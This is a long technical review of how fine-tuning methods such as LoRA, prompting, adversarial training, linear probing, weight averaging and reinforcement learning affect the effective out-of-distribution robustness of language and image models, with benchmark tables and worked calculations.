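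Awadalla and colleagues tested prefix tuning, LoRA and two kinds of adapter on models of different designs and sizes. The resulting models were not noticeably more or less robust than models with all weights trained. This was true whether the models used a span-prediction layer or wrote their answers as text. The study did not include prompt tuning, so the TextbookQA result remains unexplained.

Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning mostly agree. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of how training on one task or language affects others, found an average difference of 0.04 percentage points between the two methods, but the two methods agreed on whether the training helped or hurt in only about 67% of individual cases.

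*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* (2024) found a different result with the image model CLIP, which it adapted to ImageNet and tested on four shifted versions of that dataset. Parameter-efficient methods were consistently more robust than full fine-tuning, including some that scored lower on ImageNet itself. One possible reason for the difference is that CLIP can already classify images before fine-tuning, so freezing its weights preserves that ability, whereas BERT starts with an untrained output layer and can't yet answer questions. This wouldn't explain why freezing also made no difference for the question-answering models that write their answers.

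Preserving more of the base model does not necessarily help either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fit their fine-tuning task equally well and found that those trained with LoRA usually lost less of their ability to predict pretraining text, though with large learning rates they sometimes lost more. But a model can evidently retain more general language ability and still rely on patterns that fail elsewhere. *FiLoRA* (2026) provides some evidence of this, since removing shortcut cues from the input substantially changed the predictions of fully fine-tuned, LoRA-tuned and prompted models. The paper uses these models as baselines to promote its own method, but the finding is consistent with the absence of an effect in question answering.

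### Training with noise: RXF and FreeLB

RXF and FreeLB are fine-tuning methods meant to make language models more robust. Both slightly alter the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and train the model so that its output doesn't change too much in response.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, introduced RXF as a remedy for the way that ordinary fine-tuning erodes the general-purpose representations of a pretrained model. In the R3F variant, the model processes each training example x twice, once unchanged and once with small random noise z added to the embeddings. The training objective penalises any difference between the two outputs:

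loss = task loss + λ · KL_S(output for x, output for x + z)

KL_S is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. λ is the weight on the penalty, which Awadalla and colleagues set to 1. The R4F variant also limits how sharply the output layer can respond to a change in its input.

To test the representations, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, froze it, and trained only a linear layer for each of six other tasks. One of the two variants did best on every task. They also trained a multilingual model on English sentence pairs and tested it in fourteen other languages. R4F raised accuracy in English from 89.1 to 89.6, and the average over the other languages from 80.3 to 80.8. Since both rose by half a point, the model looks slightly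 better overall, but without a baseline trend we can't tell whether it is also more robust.

FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) replaces random noise with a targeted attack. It starts from a small random change to the embeddings and adjusts that change step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. At each step, it also computes how the model's weights should change. It then updates the weights once, using the average over all steps. The model thus learns from several increasingly difficult versions of each example, with little more computation than the attack alone requires. FreeLB raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The training and test data for these scores came from the same sources.

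Awadalla and colleagues found that neither method noticeably improved the effective robustness of encoder-only models fine-tuned for question answering. This is probably because both methods protect against tiny perturbations around the training examples, while product reviews and science textbooks differ from SQuAD passages in other ways. That explanation would also fit the finding that, for image classifiers, robustness to synthetic changes is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

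### Prompting without changing the weights

In the zero-shot tests, Awadalla and colleagues ended the prompt with a cue for the answer and let the model write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the in-context tests, they added one or four solved SQuAD examples to the prompt. They repeated these tests three times with different random examples, except for OPT with 175 billion parameters, which they ran once with one example and once with four.

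Models adapted in these two ways lie well above the baseline trend. Within the in-context group, too, models with higher SQuAD scores reliably have higher OOD scores.

Truncating the passages may even have made the in-context models look less robust than they are. To fit the prompts into the models' limited context, the researchers cut the passage in each solved example to 100 tokens and the test question's passage to 200. SQuAD's passages are single paragraphs, so they lose little, but news articles and collections of search results are often much longer. If the cut removes the sentence with the answer, the model can't find it. This would lower OOD scores more than ID scores.

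### The same OOD score by two routes

The prompted models had higher effective robustness but did not score higher on OOD data. The best in-context model and the best fully fine-tuned model had about the same average score on the fifteen OOD datasets, even though the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

The in-context model's high effective robustness thus follows arithmetically from its low SQuAD score. The fine-tuned model may have learned SQuAD-specific habits that add ten points on SQuAD but don't help on other datasets, or the in-context model may fail at something that SQuAD tests and the other datasets don't reward. Whether SQuAD is a fair reference test for a model that never trained on it is disputed.

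Part of the low score may also come from the form of the answers. If a model finds the right words but adds one superfluous word for every two correct ones, its precision is two thirds and its recall is one, so its F1 is 80 instead of 100. If BERT-Large did this on every question, its 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews would fall by a fifth, to 74.2 and 64.6. The two-point line from the worked example predicts only 52.5 on Amazon for a model with 74.2 on SQuAD, so the extra words would have raised BERT-Large's effective robustness by 12 points. Zero-shot models are especially likely to add such words, since nothing in the prompt shows how short an answer should be.

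Awadalla and colleagues recommended work on raising the ID scores of in-context models, because these models follow a separate, higher trend. If a better in-context model moved up that trend, it should overtake the fine-tuned models on OOD data. Two months earlier, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) had reported results for a stronger model in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 eight solved examples from the MRQA training datasets and compared its scores with those published for the two T5 models above.

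| Dataset (F1) | T5, full fine-tuning | T5, prompt tuning | GPT-3, in-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | 94.9 | 94.8 | 87.8 |
| BioASQ | 77.9 | 79.1 | 86.2 |
| DROP | 68.9 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| DuoRC | 68.9 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| RACE | 59.8 | 60.7 | 69.0 |
| RelationExtraction | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
| Mean of the six OOD sets | 69.7 | 71.7 | 77.9 |

(Si and colleagues print 77.2 as GPT-3's average, but their six scores average 77.9.)

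GPT-3 is 7.1 points behind the fully fine-tuned T5 on SQuAD and 8.2 points ahead on the other datasets. Since the in-context model is better out of distribution in absolute terms, superfluous words can't explain the result. TextbookQA again accounts for much of this lead, which shrinks to 3.8 points without it. GPT-3 may know a lot of the middle-school science that TextbookQA covers. Delphi, the most robust system in the 2020 study, scored 68.5 on average.

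Si and colleagues also tried prompts with examples from each OOD dataset. The average was 77.2, no better than with examples from other datasets. They suggest that the model uses the examples mainly to identify the task, and learns little from them about what the data look like. If so, in-context learning produces so little specialisation because the model learns almost nothing specific to SQuAD from the SQuAD examples.

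The two approaches also perform similarly under distribution shift in other tasks. On MultiNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 89.1 and GPT-3 scored 77.6. On HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words between the sentences, they scored 77.1 and 75.3. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with artificial languages. Fine-tuned models learned the rules of an invented language better than in-context models when the test strings came from that language, but the two were almost equal on increasingly different languages.

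However, in-context learning doesn't always make models robust. Si and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-3 on recognising paraphrases, using Quora question pairs as the ID data and PAWS as the OOD test. The sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The version used for most of their experiments scored 83.5 on the Quora questions and 73.7 on PAWS. An earlier version with 175 billion parameters scored 72.4 and 42.4 with the same number of examples in the prompt. Its PAWS score was barely higher than the 40.1 of a fine-tuned BERT. PAWS is an artificially difficult test rather than a natural distribution shift, but the gap between the two versions shows how much robustness depends on the base model.

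### Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples

Fully fine-tuned and zero-shot models differ in how much SQuAD data they learn from and in whether their weights change. Few-shot fine-tuning helps separate the effects of these two differences. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models on 16 SQuAD questions, then on 32, and so on up to 1,024, with three random samples at each size.

Models with a new span-prediction layer stayed close to the baseline trend even when trained on only a few examples, so a small training set doesn't by itself make a model robust. The baseline trend is fitted to fully fine-tuned models, which mostly have high SQuAD scores, so it has to be extended far down to reach the zero-shot models. If few-shot span-prediction models with lower scores still lie near the line, the extension is probably sound, at least on average.

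Few-shot prompt fine-tuning gave higher effective robustness than any other method that changes the weights. It uses the model's existing output layer, which can already produce sensible text and, in some models, answers, so fine-tuning needs to change less than it would with a new output layer, which starts from random weights and learns only from SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues think the model keeps some of the robustness it had in the zero-shot setting.

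GPT-2 XL and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo lay above even the other models in this group. The researchers link this to their better zero-shot ability. But these two were also the largest in the few-shot experiments, and both are decoders, so size or architecture could equally be the cause. The few-shot tests included no T5 with several billion parameters, which could have helped separate the effects of size and architecture.

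The effective robustness of the few-shot GPT models fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while their SQuAD scores improved. With 16 examples they resembled zero-shot models, and with 1,024 they approached fully fine-tuned ones. The paper is less clear about prompt fine-tuning on the full training set. It lists only the few-shot version as an exception to the common trend, but later describes prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust than span prediction. These statements would both be true if the advantage shrinks with more data but doesn't disappear entirely.

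Effective robustness can fall even when extra training examples raise the OOD score. Suppose that more examples raise the earlier hypothetical system's F1 from 60 to 80 on SQuAD and from 45 to 62 on Amazon reviews. The line now predicts 59.8 on Amazon, so effective robustness drops from 6.8 to 2.2 despite the 17-point gain there. Explaining why fine-tuning has this effect requires following a model through its training.

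### In-context learning and fine-tuning at equal size

The study's in-context models have up to 175 billion parameters, while its fine-tuned models have at most 1.5 billion. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, list the study among comparisons they consider unfair, because an effect of model size could be mistaken for a difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

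They repeated the comparison with seven OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model got 16 examples, either in its prompt or for few-shot prompt fine-tuning, and they repeated this with ten random samples of examples. The ID data were MNLI and RTE, a smaller dataset for the same task. The OOD test was the part of HANS where all the words of one sentence also occur in the other. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher on HANS than the in-context ones. At 30 billion, the difference was within about 2 points. Fine-tuning also scored higher at most sizes of Pythia, a second family of models.

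The objection weakens any claim that changing a model's weights necessarily makes it generalise worse. It weakens the main question-answering results less, because Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on a few examples without adding a new output layer, an approach the earlier study had also found to be unusually robust. They also compared OOD accuracy directly, without a baseline trend, and HANS tests whether a model relies on one particular shortcut, not how well it handles new text by other writers.

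Their results do cast doubt on the finding that size makes no difference. In the smallest OPT models, more training examples raised ID accuracy, but accuracy on HANS stayed low. In the larger ones, OOD accuracy rose too. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy therefore changed with size, but over a range of sizes that BERT and GPT-2 don't reach. LoRA, however, again performed about as well as training all the weights.

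In newer work, neither method is better in every case. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) taught models invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested what the models could infer from them. With the same data, in-context learning generalised more flexibly overall, though fine-tuning also succeeded in some cases, such as reversing a relation that belonged to a larger body of facts. Fine-tuned models did better when their training data also included inferences that the model had drawn in context. This task differs from answering questions about Reddit posts, but the result suggests that some of the weakness of fine-tuning comes from the training examples and can be reduced by changing them.

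### Datasets that depart from the average

On most of the fifteen datasets, Awadalla and colleagues found about the same pattern as in the average. They describe exceptions on three.

On the new Wikipedia questions from SquadShifts, all models score almost the same as on SQuAD. Because the baseline is close to equal scores on the two datasets, a robust method has hardly any room to rise above it. Including this dataset in the average therefore makes differences between methods look slightly smaller.

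SearchQA pairs quiz questions with text from search results. Improvement on SQuAD brings less improvement here than on other datasets, and most zero-shot and in-context models lose their advantage and are less robust than the fine-tuned models. GPT-J, the 175-billion-parameter OPT and models trained with few-shot prompt fine-tuning remain ahead. Search results are long, so shortening the passages may partly explain the poor in-context results, although the two large models stayed ahead under the same limit. GPT-3 also did well on SearchQA in tests by Si and colleagues, scoring 87.3 F1 compared with 84.7 for a system that had SearchQA among its training datasets. A large model may often be able to answer a quiz question without the passage.

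The third exception is DROP, whose questions require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a Wikipedia passage. Scores on DROP rise slowly up to about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that, so the trend has two straight pieces. A line fitted only to fully fine-tuned models follows the steep piece, and its extension predicts scores that are too low for weaker models. Few-shot and zero-shot models can then lie above the line, and so appear effectively robust, simply because the trend isn't straight.

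All the training examples came from SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best basis for a system that has to work in many domains, because most of it comes from Wikipedia. Training on news or medical questions might change the slope of the baseline, and perhaps also the ranking of the methods. The researchers also left out models with task-specific components, such as a BERT that can carry out arithmetic, which had improved results on DROP. Such a component could raise a model far above the trend on one dataset without helping it on the other fourteen.

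## What happens to effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds

The GPT models in the 2022 question-answering study lost effective robustness as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024, but each was a separate, finished model. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured the ID and OOD accuracy of individual models after every epoch (one pass through the training data) of fine-tuning. All their models were image classifiers, so their results can only suggest what happens in language models.

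### The rise and fall in image models

The researchers fine-tuned some pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version, as the out-of-distribution test. They took other networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects in various scenes).

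Every pretrained network rose above the baseline trend during fine-tuning, peaked, and then sank back towards it. OOD accuracy still rose during this decline, but by less than the trend predicts from the gains in in-distribution accuracy. Networks that started from random weights never rose noticeably above the trend. The pattern held with other learning rates and loss functions, and when only the last layer was trainable. By the end of training, effective robustness had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, though a large model pretrained on JFT kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

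Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in those with larger and more varied pretraining data, although the benefit of more JFT images eventually levelled off. Awadalla and colleagues found no effect of size in BERT and GPT-2, but they compared models at the end of fine-tuning, when most of the peak effective robustness may already be gone. Training on the standard ImageNet set between broader pretraining and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but a lower final accuracy.

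When their effective robustness peaked, these models also correctly classified some examples that more accurate models got wrong, as Mania and Sra had guessed CLIP would. Andreassen and colleagues measured the probability of this on ImageNet, called the dominance probability, and found it higher for both zero-shot CLIP and a JFT model at its peak than for any standard model. The JFT model correctly classified 237 of the images that every standard model got wrong, or about 10%. After full fine-tuning, its errors again resembled those of the standard models.

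None of the attempts to preserve the peak in effective robustness worked. Fine-tuning a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but did not raise effective robustness. Keeping the pretrained output layer, by matching CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's, made no significant difference either.

### How a new output layer can distort pretrained features

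*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes an explanation for why fine-tuning can harm OOD accuracy. A new output layer starts with random weights, so the model's first predictions are badly wrong, and these large errors cause large updates to the pretrained layers as well. The updates change the model's features for inputs like the training data but leave its features for other inputs mostly unchanged. The output layer then learns to fit the changed features and does badly on inputs whose features haven't changed in the same way.

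They analysed this in a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the output layer. With squared error, the update to B from a training example (x, y) is proportional to

(y − f(x)) · v xᵀ

Because of the factor xᵀ, B changes only in directions spanned by the training inputs. If u is perpendicular to every training input, Bu stays the same throughout training.

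For example, suppose that inputs have two parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, is already perfect. The output layer is a single number v, which starts at 0 and should be 1. In all the ID data, x₂ = 0.

If only v is trained, it rises to 1 and the model is right on every input. If all the parameters are trained, v and b₁ rise together until v·b₁ = 1, while b₂ gets no updates. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at 1 throughout, so training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model is then right on all ID data, but for the OOD input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early makes the OOD error larger, because v is smaller before the end of training. If v starts at 1, there is no error, so training changes nothing.

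Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. If the OOD data lie partly outside the directions covered by the training data, fine-tuning from a random output layer has some OOD error at every point in training, even with perfect pretrained features.

### Training the output layer first

The remedy, which follows from the last case in the example, is to train the output layer alone and then fine-tune all the weights from there. Kumar and colleagues tested this on six image datasets with ten OOD test sets.

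| Method | Mean ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On ImageNet, full fine-tuning and output-layer-first training both reached 81.7% ID accuracy, but output-layer-first training scored about 12 points higher on average across four shifted versions. Because ID accuracy was equal, that whole difference is effective robustness. On DomainNet, the models train on sketches, and the OOD test uses photographs, clip art and paintings. Output-layer-first training also had higher ID accuracy there, 91.6% compared with 84.5%, so the usual relationship between ID and OOD accuracy may explain part of its 25-point OOD gain.

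The researchers checked the mechanism by measuring how far features moved during fine-tuning on a set of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features moved farther, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model some directions don't move at all. The remedy had a much clearer effect, cutting the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Early stopping was not a substitute for it, since full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% even when the OOD test data were used to choose the stopping point, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

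When the pretrained features were worse or the shift was small, full fine-tuning beat training the output layer alone. On CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training the output layer alone scored 82.7%. Both scores are within 0.4 points of the trend found by Andreassen and colleagues, which predicts 92.5% and 82.3% from the two methods' in-distribution accuracy. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model scored only 0.6 points above the trend.

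Feature distortion can't fully explain the fall in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues observed, because effective robustness disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 even when only the last layer was trainable and the features couldn't change. It also disappeared when the output layer was already pretrained. An output layer can probably specialise by itself, by relying on the existing features that work best on the in-distribution data.

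Freezing the features can also reduce out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on image data from six domains. Training only the output layer gave the lowest OOD accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%.

### Testing the explanation on language models

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) applied output-layer-first training to RoBERTa. Features again moved less than in standard fine-tuning, and the paper identified a second reason for this. When the output layer trains alone, its weights grow very large; on the inference dataset RTE, their overall size rose from 0.78 to 31. With larger output weights, a small change in the features produces a large change in the prediction, so the features need to move less.

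The method reportedly outperforms standard fine-tuning both in distribution (ID) and out of distribution (OOD). Because ID accuracy often improved too, for example from 92.4% to 94.5% on the sentiment dataset SST-2, a higher OOD score alone doesn't show that the method raises effective robustness.

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) compares, at equal accuracy, two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Standard fine-tuning added a new two-layer output network with random weights. Prompt fine-tuning added a template with a blank after the input, and the model filled in the blank using its existing output layer. TextFooler, an attack program, then replaced words with similar ones to make the models fail. This is an adversarial shift, not a natural one.

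To compare the two methods at equal clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text), they trained models on random samples of 0.05% to 10% of the training data. At any given clean accuracy, the prompt version was more accurate under attack. They then changed one part of the method at a time, using the full training set.

| RoBERTa on BoolQ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two new output layers (standard) | 80.6 | 28.2 |
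| Two new layers, the last one trained first | 81.3 | 33.9 |
| One new layer | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| One new layer, trained first | 81.6 | 37.5 |
| Existing output layer, applied to the start-of-text marker | 82.4 | 36.5 |
| Prompt fine-tuning, one template | 81.9 | 35.9 |
| Prompt fine-tuning, four templates | 82.0 | 42.9 |

Removing the larger of the two random layers raised accuracy under attack by 9 points and barely changed clean accuracy. Removing the other layer as well brought no further gain. Prompt fine-tuning with a single template was no better than these variants, and the last 7 points came from averaging predictions over four templates. An attacker then has to fool the model on several versions of the question at once. This benefit may not carry over to new text by other writers.

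Raman and colleagues also credit the similarity between filling in blanks and RoBERTa's pretraining task. As evidence, they found that prompt fine-tuning had no advantage when they started from an untrained RoBERTa (11.7% accuracy under attack, against 14.8% for the standard method). But this result fits both explanations, since an untrained model has no useful features for a random layer to distort. The meaning of the answer words hardly mattered. With "jack" and "john" in place of meaningful answers, accuracy under attack was 42.1%.

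They also tested natural shifts by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets and testing on the other four. Mean ID accuracy was similar for prompt fine-tuning (91.6%), output-layer-first training (91.8%) and the standard method (91.3%). Mean accuracy over the 20 pairs of different datasets was 89.2%, 87.4% and 86.7%, respectively. (The paper's averages are slightly higher because they include the ID tests.) Training the output layer first recovered only about 0.7 points of prompt fine-tuning's 2.5-point advantage over the standard method. This is better evidence than the attack results that something besides the random output layer matters, and similarity to pretraining is a plausible candidate.

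### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Another way to keep some of the pretrained model's robustness is to undo part of the fine-tuning afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

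Their main experiments used CLIP and ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues published the coefficients of their ImageNetV2 trend (slope 0.9225, intercept −0.4896 on the logit scale), so we can calculate the effective robustness of each version.

| CLIP version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 | 73.4 |
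| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning removed all the effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and averaging restored about a third of it. The averaged model was also more accurate than the other two on ImageNet and on the five shifted test sets combined.

When only the output layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model is more confident on most shifted images and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever model is more accurate. This reasoning doesn't extend directly to whole networks, because their outputs aren't linear in their weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network no better than chance. Fine-tuning evidently keeps the weights close enough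 to the pretrained ones that accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two models, but Wortsman and colleagues don't establish why.

The learning rate used for fine-tuning can greatly affect accuracy under distribution shift. Two rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other gave accuracies as much as 8 points apart under shift. A developer who chooses settings by in-distribution accuracy alone would miss this difference.

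The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, which rules out a BERT model with a new span-prediction layer. Generative language models meet this condition, but the tests on them don't measure effective robustness. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late checkpoints from fine-tuning on worked solutions, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a competition maths problem was correct. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found averaging particularly effective at reducing the loss of language skills when developers train models on human preferences. Both results suggest that averaging preserves useful abilities in language models, but neither compares OOD scores at equal ID scores.

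### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

All the fine-tuning described so far was supervised, meaning that the model learned to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several studies from 2025 concluded that models memorise their training data under supervised fine-tuning but generalise under reinforcement learning.

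Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, re-examined this claim by testing checkpoints throughout training, much as Andreassen and colleagues had. In their main task, a model must combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. With Llama-3.2-11B, OOD accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while ID accuracy continued to rise. The effect was stronger than in the image study, where OOD accuracy itself didn't fall.

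Reinforcement learning recovered part of what was lost but rarely beat the early peak. It helped only when it started from intermediate checkpoints, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the in-distribution problems and so produced a useful mix of right and wrong answers. The researchers think it helps because many hands of cards have several solutions. Supervised training penalises a correct formula that differs from the given one, while reinforcement learning rewards any correct formula.

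Changing the rules of a card game is not a natural distribution shift. Jin and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on general maths and tested them on other benchmarks, including science questions, instruction following and truthfulness.

| Model and stage | ID maths | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, best OOD checkpoint | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, end of supervised fine-tuning | 62.5 | 51.1 |
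| Qwen-2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, best OOD checkpoint | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, end of supervised fine-tuning | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 43.6 |

Each model's in-distribution scores are nearly equal in its last two stages, so the gains of 3.5 and 1.6 points on the other benchmarks don't come from better maths. But the study has no baseline trend, and these benchmarks are different tasks, so they measure retained abilities rather than effective robustness in the strict sense.

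Generalisation also depends on the quality of the supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on suitable data can generalise as well as reinforcement learning or better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for short training, uneven data and weak base models, and for often measuring whether models keep old abilities instead of whether they generalise new ones.

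In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal ID performance. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on maths, science questions and tool use, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its scores on unrelated benchmarks. At the same new-task score, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

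The loss depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence). A curve based on this distance alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. Reinforcement learning keeps the distance small because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. The algorithm itself seems to matter less, since in the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions preserved more than reinforcement learning did.

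These results concern performance on other tasks, not on the same task with data from a new source. A model can keep its earlier abilities and still lose its effective robustness, as the ResNet did when it continued training on ImageNet images.

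## Whether models that need fewer training examples are more robust

Among the GPT models in the question-answering study, those that had seen the fewest SQuAD examples had the highest effective robustness, and pretrained image models lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on. Perhaps a model that sees fewer ID examples has less chance to learn their artifacts. If so, when two models have the same ID score, the one that needed fewer examples to reach it should have the higher OOD score. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this hypothesis on three language tasks in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They give an example of an artifact from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "cat" is a strong sign of a contradiction in SNLI, but a model can't learn this if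 the word never appears in its fine-tuning data.

A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer labelled ID examples to reach a given ID score. Newer base models need fewer and fewer examples, so if more sample-efficient models were also more robust, robustness would improve without any special effort. In 75 comparisons, the more sample-efficient model was more robust 28 times, about equally robust 32 times and less robust 15 times. Some of these comparisons involved models pretrained on scientific or legal text, which often lowered robustness. Liu and colleagues left this kind of pretraining out of the version of their paper published in 2023, which focuses on three other interventions.

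### Comparing models at equal ID scores

Training a model to an exact ID score is hard, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on increasingly large samples of the ID data. For each sample size, they tuned the learning rate and batch size and kept the checkpoint with the best ID score. They then interpolated between the results to estimate the OOD score at every ID score in the range.

Let g_A(x) and g_B(x) be the interpolated OOD scores of models A and B at ID score x, and let a and b be the ends of the range that both models cover. The average difference in robustness is

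(1/(b − a)) · ∫ₐᵇ [g_B(x) − g_A(x)] dx

For example, suppose model A scores 70 ID and 60 OOD after 1,000 examples, and 80 ID and 70 OOD after 10,000. By interpolation, it would score 65 OOD at an ID score of 75. If model B scores 75 ID and 68 OOD after 500 examples, it is more sample-efficient than A and 3 points more robust at that ID score.

This method needs no baseline trend because the two models have the same ID score at each point. Any baseline would predict the same OOD score for both, so the prediction cancels when one model's OOD score is subtracted from the other's. The method also avoids extending a trend line beyond the data, which the question-answering study had to do for its weakest models.

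In one comparison, BERT Base needed 50,000 MultiNLI examples to reach 79% accuracy on that dataset, while BERT Large needed 10,000. Their accuracy on SNLI was nearly the same, so needing a fifth as many examples did not make the larger model more robust.

Choosing checkpoints by ID score may understate how well a model can generalise. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on 16 examples and found that only the largest models generalised well when the researchers chose checkpoints by ID score. Some smaller models also generalised well when the researchers used OOD accuracy, and 50 OOD examples were enough to identify the checkpoints that did.

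### Average results for the three interventions

For natural language inference, the ID datasets were MultiNLI and SNLI, and the OOD tests included MedNLI, which uses clinical text. The sentiment experiments used film reviews from IMDb, single sentences from SST-2, and Amazon reviews of films and television. For question answering, the researchers trained models on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions and tested them on the other dataset and on TriviaQA, BioASQ and SquadShifts.

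| Intervention | Robustness in inference | Robustness in sentiment | Robustness in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fine-tuning instead of a new output layer | Higher, up to about 1,000 examples | Higher, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT model | Little change | Higher | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Higher | Higher | Little change |

All three interventions improved sample efficiency, though prompt fine-tuning did so only with little data. With more examples than the table shows, it performed practically the same as standard fine-tuning on both measures. This resembles the decline that Awadalla and colleagues saw in their GPT models. Even with few examples, prompt fine-tuning on MultiNLI improved sample efficiency but not robustness on SNLI.

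Raman and colleagues' adversarial experiments fit the hypothesis better. Prompt fine-tuning was both more robust and more sample-efficient than standard fine-tuning. With only 60 examples, prompt fine-tuning did well, while standard fine-tuning hardly learned the task.

Liu and colleagues studied model size using five BERT models with 2 to 24 layers, all pretrained on the same text. Larger models needed fewer examples in every task but were more robust only in sentiment analysis. The question answering result agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that BERT's size hardly affects its effective robustness.

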